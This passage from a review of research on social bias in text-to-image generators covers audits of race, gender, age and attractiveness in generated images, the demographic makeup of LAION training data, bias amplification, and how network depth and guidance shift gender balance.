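All three models showed too few Black people, but their other errors differed. Google's Imagen 4 Fast scored almost the same as FLUX but underrepresented Black people the most. The classifier labelled someone as Black in only 172 of roughly 15,000 images. The model showed fewer Black people than the census would predict for every prompt where they make up more than 5% of the reference population, and it showed far too many white people for "a person from Baltimore". In pictures of occupations, it overrepresented white people by 20%.

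FLUX.1 Schnell also showed too many white people. Its faces were the most varied of the three models overall, but its Black faces looked unusually alike. Black people also tended to have lighter skin in pictures generated from occupation prompts than in those generated from place or surname prompts.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from the census because it showed too few white and Hispanic people and too many Asian people. It overrepresented Asian people as CEOs and actors but underrepresented them as nail technicians. It would have been closer to the world population. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the skin of Black people in its images averaged 31.5, compared with 48.0 for FLUX and 50.1 for Imagen. Despite this wider range of skin tones, its images had the most similar faces and compositions.

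All three models came within 0.1 of the census for surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim. They did worse on names like Charles, which many Black Americans have but which isn't specific to one group. The models seem to respond to strong ethnic cues but not to weaker ones.

Prompts with no cue gave the least diverse results. About 96% of the people in Balestrio's images were white. Gemini's 1,600 images showed no Black or Asian people, and GPT Image's 1,600 showed 38 Black and six Asian people. DeepFace also supplied these labels, but misclassification is unlikely to explain such a large majority.

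Luo and colleagues argue that a shortage of minorities in the training data can't fully explain the bias. A model trained on few images of Black people should show few of them for every prompt. But the eight open models in their audit tended to show more white people for favourable descriptions, such as "rich", and fewer for unfavourable ones, such as "poor". This is good evidence that the models learned associations as well as overall proportions, though the associations could have come from a text encoder rather than the training images.

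The same audit found that naming a race in a prompt can also change the gender balance of the pictures. When SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, generated "a tennis player", 51% of the players were women. With "South Asian" added to the prompt, the share fell to 22%. A developer who adds races to prompts to make the pictures more diverse could therefore make the gender balance worse.

### Age and looks

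By default, image generators depict young adults. DeepFace estimated an average age of 26.5 for people in Balestrio's Gemini images and 31.7 for those in the GPT images. These estimates are rough because DeepFace is poor at judging age, but human participants in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) also assigned generated people mostly to the younger age brackets. In every model for which Luo and colleagues give figures, at least 99% of the people generated for the prompt "an attractive person" appeared to be 30 or younger.

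Women look younger than men. Leppälampi and colleagues checked their pictures for wrinkles and grey hair and found at least one of the two in 15.6% of women and 29.8% of men. Only four of the 192 women had grey hair. The pooled percentages actually understate the gap within each model:

| Signs of ageing | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Ideogram 1.0 | 19.0% | 44.9% |
| DALL·E 3 | 2.6% | 22.1% |
| Both together | 15.6% | 29.8% |

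The gap shrinks in the bottom row because DALL·E 3, which rarely showed anyone ageing, produced two-thirds of the men but only a fifth of the women. Part of the gap may come from occupation, since women and men did not appear equally often in the same jobs. The women were also smiling in 73% of cases, compared with 30% for the men. Both generators are now more than two years old, and DALL·E 3 produced only 39 women.

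*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of attractiveness in generated faces. The researchers generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems released from 2022 to 2026, including GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Most prompts named a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation, and none mentioned beauty. The audit therefore mainly tests how models depict groups named in the prompt. It uses apparent age only as a statistical control.

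Two networks trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness scored the generated faces 1.23 and 0.94 standard deviations above photographs of real people. The gap varied with the photographs used. With the first network, it was almost two standard deviations for one set of standardised portraits but close to zero for another collection of photographs.

The human ratings are more convincing. 550 US adults rated 1,374 faces on a 1-to-7 scale. Photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, from 3.43 for Stable Diffusion 3 to 5.16 for GPT Image 1.5.

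Averaged over all the systems and automated measures of attractiveness, faces from prompts with "White" scored highest, and those from prompts with "Black", "Ethiopian" and "Nigerian" scored lowest. The scoring networks may be biased towards white faces, so Alvero and colleagues tested them on photographs of real people. On the first measure, the white advantage over Black faces was 0.23 points among real people and 0.61 among generated ones. A constant bias in the scoring network would have added the same amount to both gaps, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The test can't rule out that the network reacts more strongly to smooth skin or flattering light on white faces.

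They also tested whether such faces affect how people judge others, in an experiment with 570 participants. Some first saw job applicants with generated faces that earlier raters had found highly attractive. They then recommended 72.5% of a fixed set of real candidates for interview, compared with 77.4% for participants who had seen only real faces. The generated faces differed from the real ones in more than attractiveness, so the experiment doesn't show which feature lowered the recommendation rate.

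### Photos, storyboards and comics

A single portrait leaves little room for stereotypes about behaviour. For *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) had models generate photos, storyboards and four-panel comics of the same situations. Each of their 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, described two people and an event without saying which person had a certain trait or role. The researchers labelled each picture as stereotyped, counter-stereotyped or neutral.

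Four closed models from OpenAI and Google produced photos that were stereotyped 25.9% of the time. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Comics also add reasons for what happens. They showed a truck driver who failed to help someone as confused or incompetent, but an optometrist who did the same as busy.

Stereotyped pictures were more common among the comics because fewer comics were neutral. About 62% of the photos were neutral, compared with only about 18% of the comics, because a story usually has to make clear who did what. Counter-stereotyped pictures also became more common, rising from roughly 12% of photos to 37% of comics. Among the pictures that were not neutral, the share that followed the stereotype was lower for comics (about 54%) than for photos (about 69%).

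Two open models, FLUX.1 dev and SDXL, produced almost no stereotyped pictures. They followed the prompts so poorly that 93.6% of their output was neutral, so their low stereotype scores are not evidence of fairness.

### Whether newer models are fairer

Luo and colleagues rate SDXL as fairer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 89.3 points against 86.6, while Gupta and Brown find the opposite. Both can be right, because Gupta and Brown's result concerns gender in 20 occupations, while Luo and colleagues' score combines sex, race and age and covers personal traits and relationships as well as jobs. Even very lopsided sets of images also score high under Luo and colleagues' formula.

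The figures for "an attractive person" show that a combined score can hide opposite changes. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the share of women fell from 90% to 69%, closer to an even split, while the share of white people rose from 79% to 95%. Gupta and Brown also found that the share of white people rose, from 56.7% with version 1.5 to 62.0% with version 3. Both audits contain signs that newer versions of Stable Diffusion produce less racially diverse images.

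Alvero and colleagues' automated measures rated Midjourney's faces as more attractive than photographs, by 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 but only 0.36 in version 8. In human ratings, the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. The human ratings deserve more weight, because the networks behind the automated measures were trained on photographs and may fail to capture what makes newer synthetic faces appealing.

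The average gap between generated and photographed faces can shrink while the gap between white and Black faces grows. On the first automated measure, the average gap fell from 1.28 standard deviations in FLUX.1 dev to 0.71 in FLUX.2, but the racial gap rose from 0.50 to 1.09 points on a five-point scale.

The study with the most models tells us the least about people. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They concluded that general-purpose models had become less biased and that models tuned for art and anime had become more so. But their prompts asked for 100 random objects, such as an apple, with three images of each. Their score is:

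bias = −[ln(D) + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

D is higher when unrequested objects appear in a more even mixture, H measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture, and M is the share of pictures that a classifier doesn't recognise as the requested thing. A model that makes every engineer a man could score well on these metrics, although one that always puts apples on trees would score badly.

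Even on this measure, progress was uneven. Lower scores mean less bias. Stable Diffusion's score fell from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.69 in version 2.1, rose to −1.45 in SDXL, then fell to −1.77 in version 3.5 Large. Vice and colleagues class SDXL as a photorealism model, so its higher score does not contradict the trend they report for general-purpose models.

### Why audits of finished models cannot identify the cause

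Between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, the developers changed the text encoder, captions, denoiser and tuning, and any of these changes could explain why the newer model shows more social workers as women. Alvero and colleagues acknowledge that it is similarly hard to identify the cause of differences between successive releases from Midjourney and OpenAI.

Comparisons between a model and its faster versions come closest to isolating the effect of one design decision. Developers make these versions by distillation, which trains a model to imitate a slower one in fewer steps. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, three distilled versions of SDXL scored between 85.8 and 87.8, below the original's 89.3. Results from the attractiveness audit were mixed. The advantage of white over Black faces was larger in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo than in the full model, but about the same in FLUX.1 Schnell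 and FLUX.1 dev. Distillation might therefore increase bias in some cases. Mucher and colleagues tested only fast, cheap versions, so their results may not apply to the slower models in the same families.

Outsiders often can't list the differences between closed models. Balestrio had to treat Gemini and GPT Image as black boxes, so we can't tell from the results whether their opposite gender defaults come from training images, text encoders, tuning or hidden changes to the prompt. A service may also use information the auditor didn't mean to supply. When Hammad and Sowah used Meta's Emu through WhatsApp, they noticed that it drew on information about the user.

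Companies can also change a closed model or its prompt rewriter after an audit, and researchers can't rerun the old version unless the company keeps it available. Balestrio's figures apply to the two services as they were on 28 January 2026.

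## Who appears in the training images and how well that predicts the output

Developers of closed models keep their training images private, but anyone can examine LAION, the web-scraped collection used to train Stable Diffusion and, in part, Imagen. Its first version, LAION-400M, appeared in 2021 with about 400 million captioned images that had passed a CLIP filter. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with billions more.

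In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe audited LAION-400M soon after its release. When they typed words such as "Latina" or "aunty" into a search tool that runs on CLIP, they got pornography. The tool might have been at fault, so they also searched the captions directly. For 28% of the 37,769 captions containing "Latina", the caption or web address had a term from a short list of sexual or obscene words. The figure was 34% for "Desi", a word for South Asian people, and 16% for "nun". The list included "hot" and "adult", so some of these pictures were probably innocent, but the search tool clearly wasn't the only cause of the pornographic results.

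### Counting 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in every image they could still download, 91% of the collection. A detector drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels become unreliable at that size, which left almost 200 million people in 108 million images. Human reviewers checked 200 images and found that the boxes were right in 82.5% of them. In 10%, the detector had put a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

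Three vision-language models then labelled the gender of people in a sample of 3 million boxes. The researchers selected 100,000 examples, nearly all with unanimous labels, and used them to train a classifier that labelled the rest. They did much the same for race, but found examples by searching the captions for country names and related terms. The gender labels match human judgement well, while the race labels are only about as consistent as people are with each other.

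Men appear in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. The rest contain people of both genders or give no clear sign of gender. Among people with a clear gender label, about 55% are men. White people account for about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier could not assign a race in over half the boxes, so white people make up more than half of those it could label.

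The captions also mention countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia less often than their populations would suggest. China is mentioned most often, but fewer than a quarter of the images whose captions mention it show a person. Among images that show people, the United States and India are the most common countries, with about 600,000 images each.

These labels do not include age. The best evidence on age comes from *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026), which sampled about a million image addresses from LAION-5B. Fewer than half still worked, and the recovered images contained 79,902 usable faces. FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of the faces as male, depending on the caption language. DeepFace labelled more than 70% as male, which fits its apparent tendency to misclassify women as men. Both classifiers labelled 50% to 60% of the faces as white.

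Most of the faces belonged to people aged 20 to 39. Women were more common than expected among faces under 30 by FairFace's age estimates, or under 40 by DeepFace's, and men were more common than expected among older faces. The emotion classifier labeled men's faces as angry more often and women's as happy more often. The audit of Finnish occupations found similar patterns in generated images, where women looked younger than men and smiled far more. However, the classifier is right only 66% of the time on its own test data, and it may have learned the stereotype it seems to detect.

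### Who appears with which words

The mix of people in training images varies with the words in the caption, and a model can learn those associations as well as the overall proportions. An overall count leaves out this variation. If only the overall count mattered, a model trained on LAION-400M would show about 55% men whether the prompt said "nurse" or "pilot".

Girrbach and colleagues looked for associations with crime. They collected the images whose captions contain any of 63 words, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest", and left out those with unclear or mixed labels. For each group, they calculated:

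relative change = (share among crime-captioned images / usual share in the corpus) − 1

If a group makes up 4% of the corpus but 12% of the images with crime words, its relative change is 12/4 − 1 = 2, or +200%. A result of zero means the group's share of the images with crime words is the same as its share of the corpus.

| Perceived group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
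| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the groups differ in size. Men already make up more than half of the people, so their share can't double, while the share of a small group, such as Middle Eastern people, can easily triple. A 22% fall for white people is large in absolute terms because they are a large group.

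A crime word in a caption doesn't mean that the person in the picture is a criminal. A caption with "arrest" may accompany a picture of a police officer, and one with "prosecution" a picture of a lawyer. The list also includes "battery", which must often refer to the electrical kind. The Middle Eastern figure is also less reliable because the race classifier learned from images that the researchers had found through country names. If many of those were news photographs of conflict, the classifier may too often label people in such scenes as Middle Eastern. But a model trained on these pairs can learn to associate a word with a face whatever the reason they appear together.

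The researchers scored the captions with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is, and set aside the neutral ones. Of the remaining captions, 21% were negative for images of women, 33% for men and 40% for Middle Eastern people. A hate speech classifier, however, gave higher scores to captions of women than of men. It was trained on posts attacking women and immigrants, and it gave many of its high scores to sexual content. Captions of women can therefore be more positive on average and still include more abuse.

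Girrbach and colleagues looked for broader themes by having a vision-language model describe every person, then measuring which topics came up more often than expected by chance for each group. Firearms and the military were overrepresented in descriptions of Middle Eastern men, basketball in those of Black men, and pregnancy and flowers in those of white women. These themes are weaker evidence about what image generators learned, because the generators trained on the original captions, not on these new descriptions.

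### Testing whether the corpus predicts the output

With the whole corpus labelled, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether these associations reappear in generated images. They did this for gender, in four steps:

1. They took 3,710 words that can describe people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two existing lists. They kept those that appear in at least 100 captions, which left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from the other.
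2. For each word, they found the matching images that show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women.
3. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 for "A picture of a sailor", and so on, until they had 100 images of a single person with a recognisable gender or had made 500 attempts. They then calculated the share of women among the generated people.
4. They plotted each word as a point, with its training share on one axis and its generated share on the other, and fitted a straight line.

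They judged the fit by R², which measures how much better the line predicts the generated shares than a single guess for every word:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line / sum of squared errors from the average)

Suppose there were only four words, with these invented figures:

| Word | Women in training images | Women in generated images | Prediction from the line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
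| mechanic | 20% | 10% | 16% | −6 |
| lawyer | 40% | 50% | 32% | +18 |
| teacher | 60% | 30% | 48% | −18 |
| nurse | 80% | 70% | 64% | +6 |

Without the training data, the best single guess for every word is the average generated share, 40%. The errors are then −30, +10, −10 and +30 points, and their squares add up to 2,000. The squared errors from the line add up to 720, so R² is 1 − 720/2,000, or 0.64.

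The actual R² for Stable Diffusion 1.1 is also 0.64, and for version 1.4 it is 0.63. The training shares therefore account for a little under two-thirds of the variation between words, but as the example shows, the prediction for a single word can still be far off. R² also doesn't measure whether the model shows too few women overall. If every generated share in the table were half as large, R² would still be 0.64.

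Girrbach and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. They measured whether each word's embedding was closer to pictures of women or of men, rather than generating images. R² was 0.71 with pictures from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. The fit was weaker for the shorter word list, which has more general adjectives that often appear in captions unrelated to people.

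### What else could explain the match

For Stable Diffusion, the match between training images and output could have come from the text encoder instead of the images. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the model uses a pretrained CLIP text encoder, kept fixed during training. OpenAI had trained that encoder on 400 million other captioned images from the web, so the LAION images could predict the encoder's associations without having caused them.

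The case is stronger for the CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. They had no pretrained component to inherit associations from, so whatever they associate with "sailor" must come from the corpus or from how training used it. But the test still can't separate the effect of the share of women in the matching pictures from the effect of something else in the corpus that varies with it.

CompVis did not train Stable Diffusion on the collection that Girrbach and colleagues labelled. It trained version 1.1 on the English part of LAION-5B, and then on a high-resolution subset. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two collections to be similar, and some evidence supports this. They found a similar mix of people in CC12M, another web-scraped dataset, and the gender and race figures from LAION-5B are close to theirs. But the share of women for each word could still differ between the two collections.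 If it does, the mismatch has probably weakened the fit, and the actual training data might predict the output better.

The two versions of Stable Diffusion also do not provide independent confirmation. Version 1.4 was trained further from version 1.2, which was trained further from 1.1, and all three use the same text encoder, so their results were likely to be similar.

Another difficulty is that captions differ from prompts. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of how image-generation settings affect bias, gives this as one reason a baseline for "lawyer" in LAION-5B is hard to estimate. A web caption may name the lawyer, describe the courtroom or say "female lawyer", while an auditor's prompt does none of these. The word "lawyer" may not even refer to the person in the picture, as in a caption about a lawyer's new kitchen.

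The relationship is also much stronger across thousands of words than within a narrow group. For 59 crime words, Girrbach and colleagues found only a weak correlation between gender lean in the corpus and in CLIP. Nearly all the words leaned male in both, so the corpus predicted the direction but not which words would lean most strongly.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who aren't white. If a word occurs in only a few hundred captions, perhaps a handful of the images show Southeast Asian people, too few to estimate their share. This is a serious gap because recent audits find a larger and more consistent skew in race than in gender.

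### The missing third

About a third of the variation in Stable Diffusion's gender shares remains unexplained. Some of it must come from labelling errors, differences between the two corpora and chance. With 100 images per word, chance alone can move a generated share by up to about 10 points. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raises R² by only one to three points, although the curve fits better at the extremes. Many words that appear mostly with women in the corpus still produce mostly men.

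Girrbach and colleagues think indirect associations are a more promising explanation. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pilots. Even if a corpus shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model could still connect pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. The share of women among pilot pictures would not reveal that link.

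Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this idea by changing the training data, so their study is much better evidence of cause than a correlation is. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, some on the original data and some on a balanced version in which men and women were equally common and gender was unrelated to occupation. In a third version, they also removed links between gender and possible intermediaries, such as "computer" and "briefcase".

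Balancing reduced the models' gender associations with occupations. Also removing the intermediaries made those associations worse, though it should have reduced them further if indirect links were an important cause. The researchers suspect that the balancing method couldn't satisfy so many requirements at once, so the result doesn't rule out indirect links as an important cause. On pictures with no evidence of gender, where a fair model should favour neither "man" nor "woman", removing the intermediaries helped, especially in larger models with more training.

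A good deal of bias remained after balancing. In one test, the researchers showed a newer kind of CLIP model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, the gap between how often the model chose the man and the woman fell from 38.8 points with ordinary data to 29.9 with balanced data that also accounted for intermediaries. On two other sets of pictures, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 and from 28.4 to 20.5. So the corpus causes part of the bias in CLIP, but balancing the most obvious counts removes only some of it. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) offers a theoretical reason: balancing can make two traits statistically unrelated in the data without removing the process that connected them, so they may still be connected in other ways.

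### Scarcity or stereotype

Generated images may lack diversity because some groups are rare in the training data, or because the data pairs those groups with particular words. These two problems need different remedies. Adding more pictures of Black people would address the scarcity, but it could strengthen a stereotype if the new pictures had the same kinds of captions.

Luo and colleagues argue against scarcity as the explanation for bias, using a measure they call the manifestation factor. It compares the images a model generates for opposite descriptions, such as "rich" and "poor", and starts at 0.5. It falls if the model shows too many white people for both, which they interpret as ignorance caused by scarcity. It rises if the model shows too many for one and too few for the other, which they call discrimination. All eight models scored between 0.63 and 0.66, on the side of discrimination.

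The factor combines race, sex and age, so it can't show how much of the effect is racial. It can also miss stereotypes. Suppose a model depicts 95% of rich people and 75% of poor people as white. Both figures are far above the white share of the world population, which is the reference for such prompts, so the factor would indicate ignorance despite the 20-point gap.

Luo and colleagues also use PixArt-Σ, which was trained on a much smaller dataset, to argue that stereotypes depend on what the data contains and not on how much of it there is. When prompts left race, sex and age open, PixArt-Σ had the worst bias score of the eight models, but its manifestation factor was similar to theirs. But a smaller dataset can include the same percentage of Black people as a larger one, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a group being scarce in the data. PixArt-Σ also uses T5 as its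 text encoder, while SDXL uses CLIP.

For gender, the work of Girrbach and colleagues provides a better argument. Women make up about 45% of the people with a clear gender in LAION-400M. The share of women in the training images for each word predicts most of the differences between words in the generated share of women. If only the overall head count mattered, the generated share would be about the same for every word. Stable Diffusion must therefore have learned more than how common each gender is, whether the associations entered through the images or the text encoder.

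The evidence on race is less clear. The crime-word results show that LAION-400M has racial associations as well as too few images of most groups, but the researchers could not test whether those associations carry over into generated images. Both the associations and the shortage of images may contribute to racial bias in the output.

Separating the effect of how often a group appears from the effect of what it appears with would require training models on data that differs in only one of these respects. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) did this in *Biased Heritage* for networks that classify facial expressions. They made some versions of a dataset in which one group was rarer overall, and others in which a group appeared more often with certain emotions. The links between groups and emotions affected the trained networks more than the unequal group sizes did, although the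 researchers warn that their measures may be less sensitive to the effects of group size. Scarcity could matter more in an image generator, because its output includes the people themselves, than in a classifier, which only labels the expression on a face.

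## Whether models exaggerate the skew in their training data

The LAION-400M test by Girrbach and colleagues compared words with each other, so it left open whether models exaggerate the skew they learn. Suppose women's share falls from 30% of the training images for an occupation to 15% of the generated ones. A common formula measures this amplification in percentage points:

amplification = |women's share of generated images − 50| − |women's share of training images − 50|

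In this example, the generated images are 35 points from an even split and the training images are 20 points away, so the amplification is 15 points. An occupation that went from 70% women to 85% would also score 15. A negative score means the model made the split more even. The formula fails when the majority gender changes. For example, an occupation that went from 40% women to 60% would score zero, although women's share had risen by 20 points.

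### Captions that mention gender

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, applied this formula to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, leaving out occupations in which the majority changed. They chose 62 occupations, searched the English captions of LAION-5B for each one and took 500 matching images at random. With each model, they generated 500 images per occupation from each of four prompts, for a total of 124,000. The prompts asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. A face detector removed pictures that didn't show exactly one face, and CLIP labelled the rest as male or female. The researchers kept only labels with a CLIP probability of at least 90%.

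At first, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify the skew by 12.57 points on average. In an example from Smith and colleagues, women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. However, the test prompts deliberately left out gender, while 59.5% of the training captions included it. Captions were also more likely to mention gender when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Among mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned it, compared with 30% of those for men.

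Suppose the corpus has 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of them women. At those rates, the captions would mention gender for about 14 of the women and 24 of the men. The other 62 pictures would have captions that include the word "mechanic" but don't mention gender, and only six of them would show women. Women are therefore 20% of all the mechanics but about 10% of those whose gender isn't mentioned. A model that learned this perfectly would show about 10% women for "a mechanic", since that prompt resembles the captions that don't mention gender. An auditor who compared its output with all 100 pictures would conclude that it had halved women's share.

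The actual figures for engineers fit this explanation. Women appear in 40% of the training images whose captions mention gender and in 10% of the others. They also appear in 10% of the generated images, so the model didn't amplify the skew in the training images whose captions resemble the prompt.

Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. A "president" in a LAION caption may run a business association or a basketball team, but Stable Diffusion usually draws a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used Sentence-BERT, a language model for comparing sentences, to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. The table shows the average amplification in percentage points.

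| Training images used for the comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions without gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears. The remainder depends heavily on the prompt. For version 1.4, it is 1.11 points for "a photo of the face" of someone in the occupation, which could be due to chance, but 8.72 points for "a portrait photo". The rows may also cover slightly different occupations, because the choice of captions can change which gender is in the majority and therefore which occupations the researchers left out.

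In the reverse test, which used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. Many of those captions included the person's gender, which the model followed 98% of the time, so the result for captions without gender is more informative. Amplification for those captions was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

So Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced the pattern in its captions. The prompt "an engineer" still produces 10% women, compared with 25% in the model's training images of engineers. But this finding changes the likely remedy, because the problem lies in how people write captions as well as in how the denoiser learns. Seshadri and colleagues could not measure the text encoder's contribution because CLIP's training data isn't public.

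### Face generators trained from scratch

Researchers can also avoid the mismatch by training a diffusion model on uncaptioned photographs of faces, generating thousands of new faces without prompts and comparing the two sets. Such a model has no text encoder and uses no guidance, so any change in the mix of people must come from the denoiser, the sampling process or the classifier that labels the faces.

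Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, trained one model on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. Women made up 55.3% of the training faces and 58% of the generated ones. They trained another model on the 28,760 Black and White faces in FairFace. The share of White faces rose from 57.5% in the training set to 66% in the generated set, and the share of men rose from 51.4% to 54%. Each generated set had as many faces as the training set, so random sampling would explain less than one percentage point of each change.

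They then trained models on balanced subsets of 300 to 10,000 faces. The models trained on balanced FairFace data produced too many White faces, especially with 5,000 or 10,000 training images. They also produced more women than men, although the model trained on the full set had produced more men.

In a similar experiment, *Gaussian Harmony* (Pal, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) drew balanced training sets from all 108,501 FairFace images and from FFHQ. The FairFace models still generated more men than women, too few people over 40 and too many White faces. The FFHQ models generated too many women and younger people. The paper shows the size of these shifts only in bar charts.

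The two teams agree on race but not on gender, since balanced FairFace data led to more women in one study and more men in the other. Poor training may be part of the reason. FID, a standard measure of image quality, compares generated images with real ones, and lower scores are better. Perera and Patel's diffusion model, trained on 10,000 racially balanced faces, scored 97 for White faces and 89 for Black faces. A GAN, an older kind of generator, scored 18 and 17 after training on the same number of faces, and it also kept the racial balance. The diffusion model fit its training data so badly that its results are weak evidence of what a good one would do.

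Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, found much smaller shifts. They trained diffusion models on CelebA, which has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They ran the same classifier on 10,000 generated faces and on real photographs it had not trained on, so that many of its errors would cancel out. The average shift was 0.71 points for clear-cut attributes, such as gender and eyeglasses, and 3.25 points for graded ones, such as "young" and "smiling". These are averages over many attributes, so the shift for gender or age alone could be larger or smaller. Their GAN shifted more than their large diffusion model, the opposite of Perera and Patel's result.

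Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger shifts partly to the classifier, which has to separate "young" faces from "not young" ones. Many faces fall close to that line, while few fall close to the line between male and female. If the generated faces look even slightly younger than the real ones, many more of them will be classified as young. The same problem may inflate the age skew in *Gaussian Harmony*, which divides people at age 40.

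These experiments show that a denoiser can change the mix of people even without a prompt, but they don't measure how much Stable Diffusion does so. The small models learn from tidy collections of cropped faces, while a large generator learns from hundreds of millions of varied pictures. The small models also produce faces in general, not faces of nurses, for example. Prompts add another possible source of skew, because *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) found that embeddings could skew a small model's output even when its training images were balanced.

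### The pull towards common faces

*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why a denoiser might favour the majority. It compares a trained model to a landscape in which each dip corresponds to a training image. Generation starts with noise, which sits on high ground, rolls downhill and settles in a dip. Deeper networks represent images more abstractly, which smooths the landscape until neighbouring dips merge. If the dips for three images of women and one image of a man merge, the theory predicts that the combined dip will nearly always produce a woman, although a quarter of the training images behind it show a man.

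One study trained models on the CelebA face dataset with different numbers of encoding blocks, the layers that compress the image, and generated 10,000 faces. Women made up 58.3% of the training images.

| Encoding blocks | Women in generated images |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% |
| 3 | 60.8% |
| 4 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 69.6% |
| 6 | 71.2% |

A larger network with only two blocks produced 59.2% women, so the increase seems to come from depth, not parameter count. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller diffusion model shifted more than a large one, but they varied the network's width, so the results are compatible.

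The theory can't explain the skew in models trained on balanced data. In a simulation by Hakemi and colleagues, an even split stayed almost even however much they smoothed the landscape. Something else, such as poor training or a classifier error, must have caused the skew in the FairFace experiments.

Perera and Patel suspected that the size of the dataset affects the skew. Their FFHQ models, all trained on equal numbers of men and women, produced mostly women with 300 training images, more men with 1,000 and mostly women again with 10,000. With 700 and 5,000, they stayed closer to balance. The models trained on the smallest sets copied some photographs more often than others, which could easily upset the balance and explain erratic results with a few hundred images. But the overall pattern is too irregular to predict what happens with hundreds of millions.

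### Guidance and the number of steps

The evidence about guidance is stronger, because researchers can change it on a finished model and keep everything else the same. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, divide a model's total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at the chosen guidance − share at a reference setting) + (share at the reference setting − target share)

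Part of the gap between a model's output and the target comes from guidance, and the rest comes from the model itself. Suppose the target is 50% women, and a model produces 40% without guidance and 25% at its usual guidance setting. The model then accounts for 10 points of the shortfall and guidance for 15.

Researchers generated images of 33 occupations at five guidance weights, from 1 (equivalent to no guidance) to 5. In a version of FLUX.2, women's share of the images of an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points between the settings. Most of the change in the newer models came at low weights, so a user who raises an already high setting may see little difference. In Stable Diffusion 3, race also varied, by an average of 20.2 points on the researchers' measure.

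Guidance may also help explain why generators exaggerate male majorities more than female ones. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared the gender balance in generated images with that of the US workforce, rather than the training data, in 365 occupations. Jobs held mostly by men nearly always had an even larger male majority in the images. Jobs held mostly by women more often became more female in FLUX models, but less female in Stable Diffusion models.

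Kim and colleagues measured how guidance affects the same imbalance. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority in 96.2% of their tests of male-majority jobs, but in only 39.6% of their tests of female-majority jobs. They traced the difference to the prediction the model makes without a prompt. Guidance pushes the output away from that prediction, which in FLUX.2 appears to favour women, at about 63%.

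Suppose, for example, that adding the name of an occupation to the prompt lowers women's share from 63% to 55%. Women are still the majority, but guidance exaggerates the shift towards men. In the idealised version of guidance, a weight of 4 would reduce women's share to about 31%, a shift in the same direction as in the experiment.

The researchers then shifted the embedding of the empty prompt towards "male". This moved the point at which guidance favoured neither gender from 63% women to 50%, and reduced the imbalance between male and female majorities. When they chose a suitable shift for each prompt, the average variation across guidance settings in FLUX.2 fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points, with little change in image quality. Because they changed only the guidance calculation, this is good evidence that guidance causes part of the skew.

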